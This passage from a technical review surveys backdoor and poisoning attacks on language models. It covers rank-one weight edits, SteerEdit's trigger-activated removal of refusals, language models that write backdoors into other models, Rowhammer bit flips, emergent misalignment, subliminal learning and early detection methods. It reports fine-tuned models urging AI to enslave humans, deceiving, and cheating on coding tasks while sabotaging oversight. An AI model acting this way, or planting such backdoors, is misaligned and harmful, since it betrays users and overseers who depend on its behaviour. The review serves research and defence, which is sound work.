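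They repeated this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The most informative results came from the last token of the name, in the middle feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Restoring the output of one of these layers at that token raised the probability of the right answer by up to 6.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the output of an attention layer, which carries information between tokens, raised it by at most 1.6 points at the same token.

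Meng and colleagues therefore treat a weight matrix W in such a layer as a store of associations. The layer receives a key k, a list of numbers that represents the subject, and returns a value Wk, a list that carries what the model associates with that subject. To make the layer return a new value v\* for the key k\*, they use

new W = W + (v\* − Wk\*) × uᵀ, where u = C⁻¹k\* / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The part in brackets is the difference between the wanted value and the current one. For any key k, the edit shifts the layer's output by this difference times uᵀk. Since u is defined so that uᵀk\* = 1, the chosen key k\* gets the whole correction. The matrix C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and its inverse turns u away from the directions most common among those keys, so other associations change little. The edit is called rank-one because it is a single column multiplied by a single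 row.

The earlier two-weight model shows what C does. Ordinary inputs have the key (1, 0), triggered inputs have (1, 1), and the clean weights w and b are 1 and 0. The attacker wants triggered inputs to give 11 instead of 1, an increase of 10. An edit that ignored C would split the increase evenly, adding 5 to each weight, and every ordinary answer would go from 1 to 6.

Now suppose the second entry of ordinary keys varies around zero by about 0.01. The edit, using C, changes w to about 1.001 and b to about 9.999. Triggered inputs give 11, and ordinary answers typically move by only about 0.1. This side effect would be larger if ordinary keys varied more in the second entry, so an editor who wants to keep it small needs a trigger whose key is unlike ordinary ones.

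In a test on 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. PoisonGPT, a 2023 demonstration, used the same method to plant a false fact in an open model.

### Editing in a backdoor

A backdoor doesn't fit this scheme perfectly because a trigger has to work in any sentence, while a fact concerns one subject, and the trigger's key changes with the words around it. *BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) handles this by computing the weight change from several keys, one for each of 15 example sentences containing the trigger. It also uses the clean versions of those sentences to preserve the model's ordinary answers. The method still uses poisoned examples, but only to calculate the edit.

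Li and colleagues compared BadEdit with poisoned fine-tuning on GPT-2 XL. Both attacks aimed to make the model label any film review containing the trigger as negative. Fine-tuning on all 67,349 available examples, half of them poisoned, had a success rate of 99.3% and took over two hours. BadEdit reached 100% in two minutes and used about a sixth of the graphics memory.

Most of that time saving comes from using fewer examples. Fine-tuning on the same 15 examples took 200 seconds, but the backdoor worked only 74% of the time. Fine-tuning on 1,500 examples took half an hour and raised that rate to 97%.

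The side effects differed more. The unmodified model answered 44.5% of questions correctly on an unrelated reading test. After poisoned fine-tuning on the full dataset, it answered 31.6% correctly, and after BadEdit 44.3%. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to forgetting, which narrow fine-tuning can cause even on clean data. Poisoned examples mixed into a broad training run would probably cause less of this damage.

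These results may not carry over to newer models. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* reports that, under uniform test conditions, weight-editing attacks that had succeeded on earlier models were less effective on modern open ones.

### Steering effects compiled into weights

Safety training is one reason current chatbots are harder to edit. Earlier editing attacks on refusals made the model begin its answer with a word such as "Sure", but the model then often refused or gave harmless advice.

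*Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (Yin, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, SteerEdit, that is meant to change the model's internal state instead of its opening words. It builds on activation steering, in which an operator adds a fixed list of numbers to a model's internal state while it runs. Here the numbers shift the state from its average for requests the model refuses toward its average for requests it answers. SteerEdit writes this addition into the weights, so it needs no special software, and makes it happen only when the trigger is present.

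To keep the effect from appearing without the trigger, the researchers restricted the weight change to directions that ordinary inputs hardly use. On Meta's Llama-3-8B, the edited model complied with 2.3% of harmful requests that lacked the trigger. When the researchers removed the restriction, that figure rose to 63.7%.

The table compares SteerEdit with fine-tuning on poisoned data, using a benchmark that counts an answer only if it gives usable harmful content. The last two columns show what share of its original score the model kept, averaged over tests of instruction following, truthfulness and mathematics.

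| Model | Poisoned fine-tuning, with / without trigger | SteerEdit, with / without trigger | Ability kept, poisoned fine-tuning | Ability kept, SteerEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0% / 0.4% | 60.0% / 1.0% | 86.7% | 97.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.7% / 0.1% | 53.5% / 2.3% | 81.2% | 98.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.6% / 0.8% | 45.7% / 6.3% | 92.2% | 97.2% |

SteerEdit damaged general ability less than poisoned fine-tuning did on all three models. On Llama-3-8B, poisoned fine-tuning cut the mathematics score from 74.6% to 48.8%, while SteerEdit left it at 74.0%. The results for attack success were mixed. Poisoned fine-tuning worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, and on a second set of harmful requests it also worked better on Llama-3-8B (67.0% against 52.8%).

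Poisoned fine-tuning also hid the backdoor better. Without the trigger, two of the three fine-tuned models complied with fewer harmful requests than the originals, presumably because the fine-tuning examples included refusals.

Older editing methods succeeded on only about 27% of the strict benchmark's requests on Llama-3-8B. This fits the report that these methods are less effective on newer models, although SteerEdit shows that a better edit can recover some of the loss.

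### Weights set by hand

Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, added backdoors without poisoned training. A trained image classifier contains neurons that react to odd patterns in the input but barely affect the answer. Hong and colleagues connected some of these neurons to a class they chose, and adjusted the weights so that the neurons responded strongly to the trigger and hardly at all to clean images. They used 50 to 250 sample images, but only to measure how neurons responded and whether accuracy held up.

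On four image datasets, the backdoors worked at least 96% of the time and lowered accuracy by about three percentage points at most. On CIFAR-10, 50 samples were enough for a 100% success rate, whereas data poisoning needed at least 1,000 poisoned images to reach a similar rate. The work took a few minutes on small networks and an hour on a large face recogniser.

The sample counts make the handcrafted attack look slightly better than it should. In the harder cases, Hong and colleagues also adjusted the trigger pattern to suit the network, an option the poisoning attacks in the comparison didn't have. They also needed full access to a trained model, which a data poisoner usually lacks.

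The method still depends on people who understand the network well enough to design the changes. That was a real obstacle until recently.

### Language models that write the changes

In November 2026 two groups tested whether a general language model could do the designer's job. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an inexpensive Chinese model, a plain-English description of the backdoor, about 770 labelled reviews, and tools for inspecting and changing another model's weights. DeepSeek could run the target model to test its edits but couldn't train it. Nobody told DeepSeek which layer to change or how.

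The backdoor had to make the target model classify positive reviews as negative when the symbol "§" stood alone after the word "Sentiment:". It was not supposed to react to near misses, such as the symbol followed by a full stop or placed inside the review. This is a stricter test of precision than most studies use.

Liu and colleagues ran 18 editing sessions on three open models with 0.8 to 3 billion weights. On average, the finished backdoors worked on 99.2% of reviews containing the trigger from the site used for editing, and on 97.6% of those from a different review site. A session took 16.5 minutes and cost $1.74.

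The language model rarely succeeded on its first attempt, and in 17 of the 18 sessions it revised its edits after receiving test results. Its first edits also affected 25% to 55% of the reviews in the worst near-miss case, but with the final edits the worst near-miss error averaged under 4 percentage points on the site used for editing. Backdoors developed on short business reviews affected more near-miss reviews when the researchers tested them on longer film reviews, where the worst-case error averaged 10 points and reached 17 in one session.

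Averaged over all sessions, general capabilities stayed within 1.7 points of the original models, though the smallest model lost about 2.5 points on a mathematics test, and 6.25 points in the one session where the editor changed a middle layer instead of the last one. In another session, the editor changed a single neuron, which accounts for 6,144 of the model's 1.24 billion parameters. That backdoor worked on at least 99.8% of triggered reviews and had almost no effect on near misses or mathematics.

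Liu and colleagues tested only one editing model, two sets of English reviews and one prompt format. They didn't run BadEdit, SteerEdit or poisoned fine-tuning on the same task, so their results don't show that a language model edits better than a person or more precisely than poisoned data does.

Wang, Lu and Li (2026) did compare the edits with poisoned fine-tuning in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, and they gave the editing models much less help. The editing model was given the target's weights and the instructions, but no examples of the task and no test results. It couldn't run the target or compute gradients. The table shows the edits by GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model.

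| Target and task | Method | Attack success | Clean accuracy, before → after | Weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, handwritten digits | Poisoned fine-tuning | 99.8% | 95.0% → 95.2% | 214,748 |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 95.0% → 95.0% | 6 |
| ResNet-18, photographs | Poisoned fine-tuning | 94.6% | 92.0% → 90.7% | 11.2 million |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 92.0% → 90.5% | 83,407 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, news topics | Poisoned fine-tuning | 100% | 94.8% → 94.0% | 493 million |
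| | GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 94.8% → 94.5% | 119,300 |

Both methods planted the backdoors and kept most of the accuracy. They differed most clearly in how many weights they changed, with one method changing nearly all of them and the other under 1%. Ordinary training slightly changes almost every weight, so a high count doesn't mean that poisoning took more effort or did more harm.

The other four editing models also planted the backdoor in the small digit classifier, and three of them did so in the photograph classifier. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash changed the fewest weights of any editor that succeeded on the photograph classifier, but the classifier's accuracy fell to 69.5%. All four failed on the language model, with success rates below 4%, and two still cut its accuracy to 81% or less.

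DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was one of the models that failed at editing the language model, but it succeeded throughout the study by Liu and colleagues. The targets and tasks differed, so we can't be sure why. The most likely reason is that Liu and colleagues let it test its edits and try again. If so, a cheap model with feedback can do what only the strongest editor did without feedback.

Wang and colleagues report results for the edited models they had, without complete records of failed or repeated attempts. We therefore don't know how often GPT-6 Astra would succeed if someone asked it again. They also couldn't compare how much compute the two methods used.

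### Flipping bits in memory

An attacker can change a model's weights without editing the model file, by corrupting the memory of the computer running the model. A memory chip stores each bit as a small electrical charge. Repeatedly reading the same rows of a chip can drain charge from neighbouring rows until some of their bits flip, an effect called Rowhammer. The attacker only needs to run a program on the same machine as the model, for example as another customer of a cloud service.

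Flipping a single bit can greatly change a weight. Many models store each weight as a 32-bit number, with one bit for the sign and eight for the size. Flipping the sign bit turns 0.5 into −0.5, and flipping the highest of the eight size bits turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Most of the other bits hardly affect the value.

*DeepHammer* (2020) used such flips to lower a network's overall accuracy. A backdoor requires flipping specific bits, and *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021) presented the first backdoor attack of this kind carried out from start to finish on real hardware. Earlier proposals had assumed that an attacker could flip any chosen bit and no others.

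*ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why an attacker cannot count on being able to flip a chosen bit. Successive attack designs reduced the number of bit flips needed for a backdoor from 84 to 12 and then to one. But only about 0.05% of memory cells are vulnerable, and their positions differ even between chips of the same model, so the one bit an attacker needs may be impossible to flip. The attempt also flips other bits nearby, which can spoil the backdoor or the whole AI model.

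Roy and colleagues worked in the reverse order, first measuring which bits flip on a given chip and then designing the backdoor around all of those flips, including the unwanted ones. On three commercial chips, their backdoors in two image classifiers worked nearly 90% of the time, and accuracy on clean images stayed above 83%.

The attacker still needs a copy of the weights, time on the victim's machine to measure its memory, and some control over where the model is loaded in memory. Roy and colleagues consider the attack most relevant to services that run the same model on the same machine for a long time.

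This attack leaves no trace in the training data or the checkpoint, so inspecting them would not reveal it. It is also easy to undo, because restarting the model reloads the correct weights from the file.

### Access, and survival under the user's fine-tuning

Every method in this section requires write access to a copy of the model that victims will use, or access to the machine that runs it. The $1.74 per session covers only the edit, not getting anyone to use the altered copy.

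Most people who download an open model fine-tune it, so it matters whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning. Two of the studies compared how well backdoors survive when they are added by changing the weights directly and when they are added by poisoned training. The table gives the attack success rate before and after further training on clean data.

| Study and task | Poisoned training, before → after | Direct change, before → after |
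|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, GPT-2 XL, film reviews | 73.7% → 22.2% | 100% → 100% |
| Li and colleagues, GPT-J, film reviews | 95.0% → 0.0% | 100% → 89.3% |
| Hong and colleagues, CIFAR-10, checkerboard trigger | 98% → 82% | 97% → 88% |
| Hong and colleagues, CIFAR-10, watermark trigger | 100% → 96% | 100% → 92% |
| Hong and colleagues, face recognition | 97% → 94% | 99% → 98% |

Li and colleagues found a huge advantage for editing, but their poisoned models had learned the backdoor from the same 15 examples as BadEdit, far too few for fine-tuning to work well. The comparison therefore shows that editing makes better use of a tiny dataset, not that an edit outlasts a backdoor trained on plenty of poisoned examples. In tests by Hong and colleagues, edited and poisoned backdoors started out about equally strong and lasted about equally well, though the poisoned one lasted slightly longer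 with the watermark trigger.

How a backdoor entered the weights therefore seems to matter less than whether clean training affects the weights behind it. Li and colleagues chose rare words as triggers so that a user's data would seldom contain them. Hong and colleagues kept the altered neurons nearly inactive on clean images, so the gradients for the changed weights stayed close to zero. Both put the backdoor in a flat direction of the clean loss, like the weight b in the two-weight model.

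Poisoned data can also move the weights in such a direction, but the poisoner has to rely on the developer's training to do it. An attacker who edits the weights directly can choose the direction and can test a copy by fine-tuning it before release.

Broader fine-tuning is a better test of ordinary use, since many users train a model on general instructions. Li and colleagues fine-tuned their edited models on Alpaca, a public dataset of instructions and answers. A backdoor that changed the model's answer about a person's native language still worked more than 99% of the time. The success rate of another, which made the model's opinions negative, fell from about 97% to between 82% and 85%.

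There is much less evidence on whether backdoors made with the newer methods survive further training. Liu and colleagues call their backdoors persistent because they still work after someone saves and reloads the file, which is a much easier test than further training. Yin and colleagues tested SteerEdit against filters and safety reminders applied to the prompt, neither of which changes the weights. BadEdit's good results come from models released in 2019 and 2021, so we don't yet know how well an edited backdoor in a current chatbot would survive fine-tuning by its user.

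## Experiments on how a narrow corruption changes general behaviour

Most of the attacks described so far aimed at one behaviour, such as a wrong label after a trigger. Experiments since 2025 show that poisoned data can also change a model's overall behaviour, sometimes to a surprising degree, but in many of the cases tested it didn't. The evidence is much stronger for fine-tuning than for pretraining.

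### Why a narrow lesson can spread

A gradient step changes every weight that influenced the model's answer, and many of those weights also influence answers on other subjects. Suppose a model has a weight g that affects all its answers and a weight c that affects only its code. The "badness" of its code is g + c, and the badness of everything else is g. Both weights start at 0. A developer then fine-tunes the model on code with a badness of 1, minimising the squared error. The gradient is the same for both weights, so they rise together and stop at 0.5. The badness of the code is now 1, but the badness of everything else has also risen, from 0 to 0.5.

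The model could have fitted the examples equally well with g = 0 and c = 1, a purely narrow change, or with g = 1 and c = 0, a purely general one. Gradient descent makes a larger change to whichever weight has more influence on the output. If g counted double, so that code had a badness of 2g + c and everything else 2g, training would stop at g = 0.4 and c = 0.2, leaving everything else with a badness of 0.8.

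Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found evidence of this sharing in real language models. Narrow fine-tuning shifted a model's internal state on both the training prompts and unrelated test questions, and the two shifts overlapped moderately to strongly. They also varied the learning schedule to look for a narrower solution, but none of their strong runs behaved better on other subjects while fitting the training data equally well.

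### Insecure code and its controls

The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe experiments they first released in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no warning or comment.

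The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. It also said that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and gave dangerous advice in response to harmless questions. On eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, a judge model rated 20% of its answers as misaligned, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

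Three controls narrowed down the cause:

- Models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, so training on code alone doesn't explain the effect.
- Models trained to comply with harmful requests did comply, but they didn't show the same broad misbehaviour. The insecure-code models usually still refused such requests.
- Models trained on the same insecure code, but with users asking for it for a legitimate purpose such as teaching, also stayed aligned on the standard questions.

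Based on the third control, Betley and colleagues suggest that the assistant's apparent intent matters more than the code itself. It is malicious to give someone flawed code without telling them, but not to give it to a teacher who asked for it.

Researchers also trained models that misbehaved only when a trigger, such as a particular word, appeared in the user's message. This is a backdoor, but the trigger causes a general change in behaviour instead of one chosen output, so an attacker wouldn't have to write examples of everything the model should do wrong.

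Stopping training early is unlikely to help. In an open model from Alibaba, the insecure-code runs began to show more misalignment than the secure-code runs after about 40 steps, when the model was already learning the coding task. Both the insecure coding and the misalignment then kept increasing.

### Characters learned in pretraining

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI got the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. It also appeared when they used reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers. A reward is only a number, so it carries far less information about how to misbehave than 6,000 written examples do. The researchers took the reinforcement learning result as a sign that the model already had some general representation of bad behaviour that training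 could strengthen.

They looked for it with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal state into features, only a few of which are active at a time. From 2.1 million features in GPT-4o, they picked the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest responded to quotes from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the internal state of the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed them.

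According to this account, a model learns many characters from its pretraining text, including villains. Strengthening a villain lowers the training loss by making bad code or bad advice more likely, but the villain also behaves badly in other ways. In the small example, g would be the weight that controls the character. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models. Boosting a single feature caused misalignment in up to 62% of answers. A search of a million web documents for text related to these features found recurring stories about villains and domination.

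Other explanations rely less on the model taking on a villainous character. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) attributes the effect to the erosion of safety training. This can't fully explain it, because the OpenAI group also found the effect in a version of GPT-4o without safety training, and Betley and colleagues found it in a model that had only been pretrained. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) accepts that training strengthens a bad character but proposes that the model's handling of characters also breaks down. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects that much of this work relies on subjectively defined changes to internal states. It instead examines whether the original model already represents the training data and the affected questions as similar, in which case the spread would be less surprising.

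*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a replication that also weakens the explanation based on intent. Insecure code led to misaligned answers in about 2% to 5% of cases, depending on the run. The version with a legitimate request, which should have been harmless if intent explained the effect, led to 4.5% to 8%. The uncertainty intervals are wide and overlap, so the results don't show that the legitimate version is worse, but they give no support to the idea that a legitimate request prevents the effect.

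### Rates that depend on the model and the test

The effect can occur in small models and with small weight changes. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports it in three model families, in models as small as 0.5 billion weights, and with a single rank-one adapter. Meng and colleagues also used a rank-one change to a weight matrix, but to edit a single fact. The size of a weight change is therefore a poor guide to how broadly it will affect behaviour.

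How strong the effect is varies enormously. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. They tested eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery, and left out questions on the subject of the training data. For each behaviour they calculated

(rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

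For example, a rise from 20% to 60% gives a score of 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. Averaged over all behaviours and datasets, the score was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B, about 0.22 for both the 4-billion-weight and 12-billion-weight versions of Gemma 3, and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Model size didn't predict the result, although more capable models had seemed more susceptible in the earlier experiments with OpenAI's models.

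Both extremes are hard to interpret. Ministral lost almost seven points on tests of general ability, so some of its apparent misalignment may be ordinary mistakes. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design, and the LoRA fine-tuning left part of most of its layers untouched, which may have protected it. Each combination of model and dataset also had only one training run.

A developer who relied on the original eight questions would have missed much of the change in behaviour. Averaged over these eight models, the insecure-code dataset scored 0.00 on those questions but 0.18 for discrimination. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

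A few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that much of this apparent recovery came from a difference in answer length between the two datasets. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could push the models back and forth between good and bad behaviour. The OpenAI group's result, which brought misalignment in GPT-4o down to 0.1% with only 120 examples of secure code, therefore calls for some caution.

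### Clean data can make the change conditional

In practice, bad examples usually reach a model alongside good ones. The small example suggests that if the developer mixes ordinary chat, with a badness of 0, into the bad code, the model will behave well in chat and badly in code, because the loss reaches zero only at g = 0 and c = 1. If the chat examples come after the bad code instead, g returns to 0 but c stays at 0.5.

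Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Conditional misalignment* when they fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mix of the insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, and GPT-4.1 to no more than about 2%. When the researchers asked the same questions but told the models to format their answers as Python code, models trained on 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1.

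These were general questions that resembled the training data only in format. The clean examples had therefore tied a broad change in behaviour to a cue, rather than confining the damage to coding. The result works like an unintended backdoor.

A second dataset consisted of recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient. When fish dishes made up 20% of the recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But it gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7% of the time when the user said they were bored on a fishing trip. It did as well as the original model on a test of truthfulness.

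Training on clean data afterwards worked better than mixing it in. After training on 10,000 helpful conversations, GPT-4o's rate of bad behaviour was near zero on the standard questions and 0.41% with the Python format. The small example predicts this advantage but not its size, since it would leave half of the bad behaviour in place.

Dubiński and colleagues also retested the control in which the insecure code had a legitimate purpose. GPT-4.1 looked aligned on the standard questions, but when they presented the questions as class material, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. For GPT-4o, the figure was only 0.3%. Some controls that seemed harmless may therefore have caused misalignment only in certain contexts, which the original questions couldn't reveal.

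### Does poison in pretraining spread as well?

Almost all of these experiments put the bad examples in the fine-tuning data. As Hu and colleagues point out, someone who can only post on the web usually can't add to that data, so the claim also has to hold for pretraining.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, changing only what the text said about AI. One model's data included an extra 1% of invented documents in which AI systems behave badly, and another's included an equal amount in which they behave well. For a third model, the researchers removed most of the text about AI. They then gave each model scenarios with a good and a bad option. The documents covered only some of these scenarios.

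| Pretraining data | Bad choices, covered scenarios | Bad choices, uncovered scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The harmful documents had a small effect that didn't spread to scenarios they left out. Choosing at random would give a score of 50%, so even 51% doesn't indicate a preference for bad behaviour. After fine-tuning for helpfulness and safety, the model pretrained on the harmful documents made fewer bad choices than the one pretrained on ordinary text. These documents had more influence when the researchers added them near the end of pretraining, and some of that influence survived fine-tuning.

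The helpful documents did change general behaviour, so a small share of pretraining data can have that effect. Good behaviour may have been easier to instil because later training reinforced it, but the drop to 6% appeared before fine-tuning. An attacker might also have a larger effect with different documents. On this evidence, though, 5 billion tokens about badly behaved AI changed general behaviour less than 6,000 coding examples did in fine-tuning.

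False facts generalise more readily. *Layer of Truth* (2025) continued the pretraining of existing models on text containing false claims. The models repeated the claims in other question formats and, less strongly, in another language, and their performance on some other tasks changed. Similarly, in the medical experiment by Alber and colleagues, false articles on one field led to more harmful answers on others. In both cases the poison affected related knowledge, which is a much narrower effect than a change in the model's character.

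Pretraining can also affect how far a later corruption spreads. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used small artificial tasks, each with a correct and a "misaligned" version, so that the researchers could control everything the model saw. They varied the share of misaligned examples in pretraining and then fine-tuned the model on one narrow misaligned task. When that task was hard, a larger share raised the ratio of spread to the effect on the task itself from about 0.20 to about 0.37, but it made little difference when the task was easy. Pretraining may therefore supply a representation that later poison strengthens, much as the persona account suggests.

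### From a poisoned model to poisoned data

Developers often train one model on the output of another, so a poisoned model can become a source of poisoned data. This is harder to prevent because of subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even if the output contains no reference to it. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded everything except correctly formatted numbers and fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same original model, on 10,000 of these lists. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

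The researchers then had a GPT-4.1 teacher, misaligned by training on insecure code, generate lists of numbers. They removed any list containing one of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the remaining lists gave misaligned answers to almost 10% of neutral questions. In a second test, the teacher wrote out solutions to school mathematics problems, and the researchers removed wrong answers and anything a judge model flagged as suspicious. The student's rate of misaligned answers was still about 8%. Students of teachers that were not misaligned stayed below 1% in both tests.

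In this experiment, training on bad code changed the weights of one model, that model generated new data, and training on the new data changed the weights of another model. Someone who inspected only the last dataset would have seen harmless-looking numbers or correct mathematics. Balcells Obeso and colleagues also found, in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), that data can pass screening and still misalign a model.

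Transmission requires the teacher and student to start from the same model or from closely matched ones. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share a starting point, passed preferences to each other, but neither reliably passed them to the smaller GPT-4.1 models, which don't share it. Putting the lists in a model's prompt instead of training on them had no effect. An attacker who publishes data from a poisoned open model can therefore expect this hidden effect mainly in models built on the same original model.

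The reason lies in the weights. Let d be the small change that turned the original model into the teacher, and let J be the matrix that converts a small weight change into a change in the model's answers to the number prompts. The teacher's answers then differ from the original model's by about Jd. If the student starts from the same weights and minimises the squared difference between its answers and the teacher's, its first step is proportional to JᵀJd. The inner product of this step with the teacher's change is

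d · JᵀJd = |Jd|²

A square can't be negative, so the student moves towards the teacher, except in the special case where Jd is zero and the student doesn't move. Cloud and colleagues prove a general version of this result for one small training step.

For example, suppose the trait depends on the weight g, the number lists depend on g + c, and the teacher has g = 1 and c = 0. A student that starts with both weights at zero and learns to imitate the lists ends up with 0.5 in each, so it acquires half of the trait. A different model might match the same lists by changing weights that don't affect the trait.

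The theorem gives the direction of a single step but doesn't predict how much of the trait the student will finally show. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA fine-tuning. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't determine whether this explanation holds for the GPT models. Cloud and colleagues found that preferences for some animals didn't transmit in some models, for reasons they couldn't identify.

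The same algebra applies however the teacher's weights were changed, so a directly edited teacher should also pull a student towards it. But a well-made backdoor hardly changes the teacher's answers to ordinary prompts, so Jd is close to zero and the student has little to imitate. The student should therefore pick up the backdoor mainly when the prompts used to generate the data contain the trigger. No experiment described here used a directly edited teacher, so this is only a prediction.

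Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a teacher model to give bad advice only when the user's name was Michael, then had it continue number lists for Michael. A student model trained on a mix of these lists and clean ones gave misaligned answers to Michael but almost never to anyone else, so the trigger had passed from one model to the other along with the behaviour. A student trained only on the lists for Michael gave few misaligned answers, with no clear link to the name. This is consistent with the group's earlier result that clean data can strengthen the effect of poisoned data.

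### Corruptions that stay narrow, and the side effects of editing

Many corruptions don't spread, and attackers often work to prevent it, as in BadEdit and SteerEdit. Some behaviours also stay fairly narrow without that effort. When the OpenAI group trained a model to cheat on real coding tasks, the model became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, but it scored 0% on the group's main test of misalignment. The share of bad data also matters. In mixtures of correct and incorrect answers on the same subject, GPT-4o became broadly misaligned when 25% of the health advice was wrong, but only when 75% of the code was.

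A model that scores zero on such a test may still have changed in a general way. In the same mixtures, the toxic persona feature was already more active at 5% bad data, when the model's answers still looked normal. It was also more active in the model that had learned to cheat.

Direct weight changes have different side effects. Researchers who edit facts have mostly measured lost ability, such as worse reasoning or forgotten knowledge. *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) measured these losses using edits from one question-answering dataset and proposed a way to reduce them, but left open whether the method would still work after more edits. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024) studied repeated edits to the same model and noted that after thousands of edits, a model can't even retain the edited facts.

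An attacker rarely needs thousands of edits, and the backdoors planted with BadEdit or by DeepSeek usually reduce the models' general ability only slightly. The damage from repeated editing is therefore a poor guide to what one malicious edit would do.

These tests of ability wouldn't detect a change of character. It seems to be an open question whether a narrow harmful edit could cause one, as narrow harmful training can. An attacker could also aim for the broad change directly. The OpenAI group made GPT-4o misaligned by adding the toxic persona feature while the model was running, and SteerEdit can write this kind of addition into the weights. Combining the two might produce a broadly misaligned model without training on poisoned examples, although the attacker would still need data to find the feature.

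## Tests of detection and removal

Most backdoors barely affect ordinary test scores, so defenders use other checks on the training data, the training run, the saved file and the finished model. Checks on the data, the run or the file can each catch only some attacks. Checks on the finished model could in principle catch a backdoor from any source, but researchers have tested them almost entirely on backdoors learned from poisoned examples.

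### Filtering and tracing the data

A filter removes only what its designers thought to look for. One that discards meaningless text would probably catch the 250 documents that taught models to write gibberish, but not a false software note in ordinary technical prose. Other filtering methods involve training a model on the data and looking for examples that form an unusual group in its internal states. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, note that these methods need the poisoned training set, so a company that receives only the weights can't use them. Some poison looks harmless, like the number lists that taught a model to answer in German.

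A cryptographic hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents. Changing one character of the file gives a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If the publisher of a list of web addresses also publishes a hash of each page, the developer can recompute the hashes after downloading and discard every page that has changed. This check defeats an attacker who buys an expired domain and replaces its content. The check also discards pages whose owners only corrected a spelling mistake, and it doesn't help with pages that already contained poison when the publisher hashed them.

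Provenance records list who supplied each part of a dataset and what happened to it afterwards. After a poisoning incident, a developer can use them to find everything else that came from the supplier of the poisoned data, but they can't establish that a supplier was honest.

### Checking the training run

In federated learning, capping updates or combining them robustly is most useful against exaggerated updates. These defences don't apply when one developer trains alone, and they can't protect the shared model from someone who edits it on the server.

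Rerunning the training can expose a direct edit to the model, but it reproduces the effect of poisoned data, as in the one-weight example. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) discuss an alternative for customers who pay someone else to train a model. The trainer proves mathematically that it ran the agreed algorithm correctly, and the customer checks the proof instead of repeating the run. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than training alone. The customer also needs assurance about the random numbers used in training, because an attacker who chooses them can sometimes plant a backdoor while following the algorithm exactly.

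### What a signed checkpoint proves

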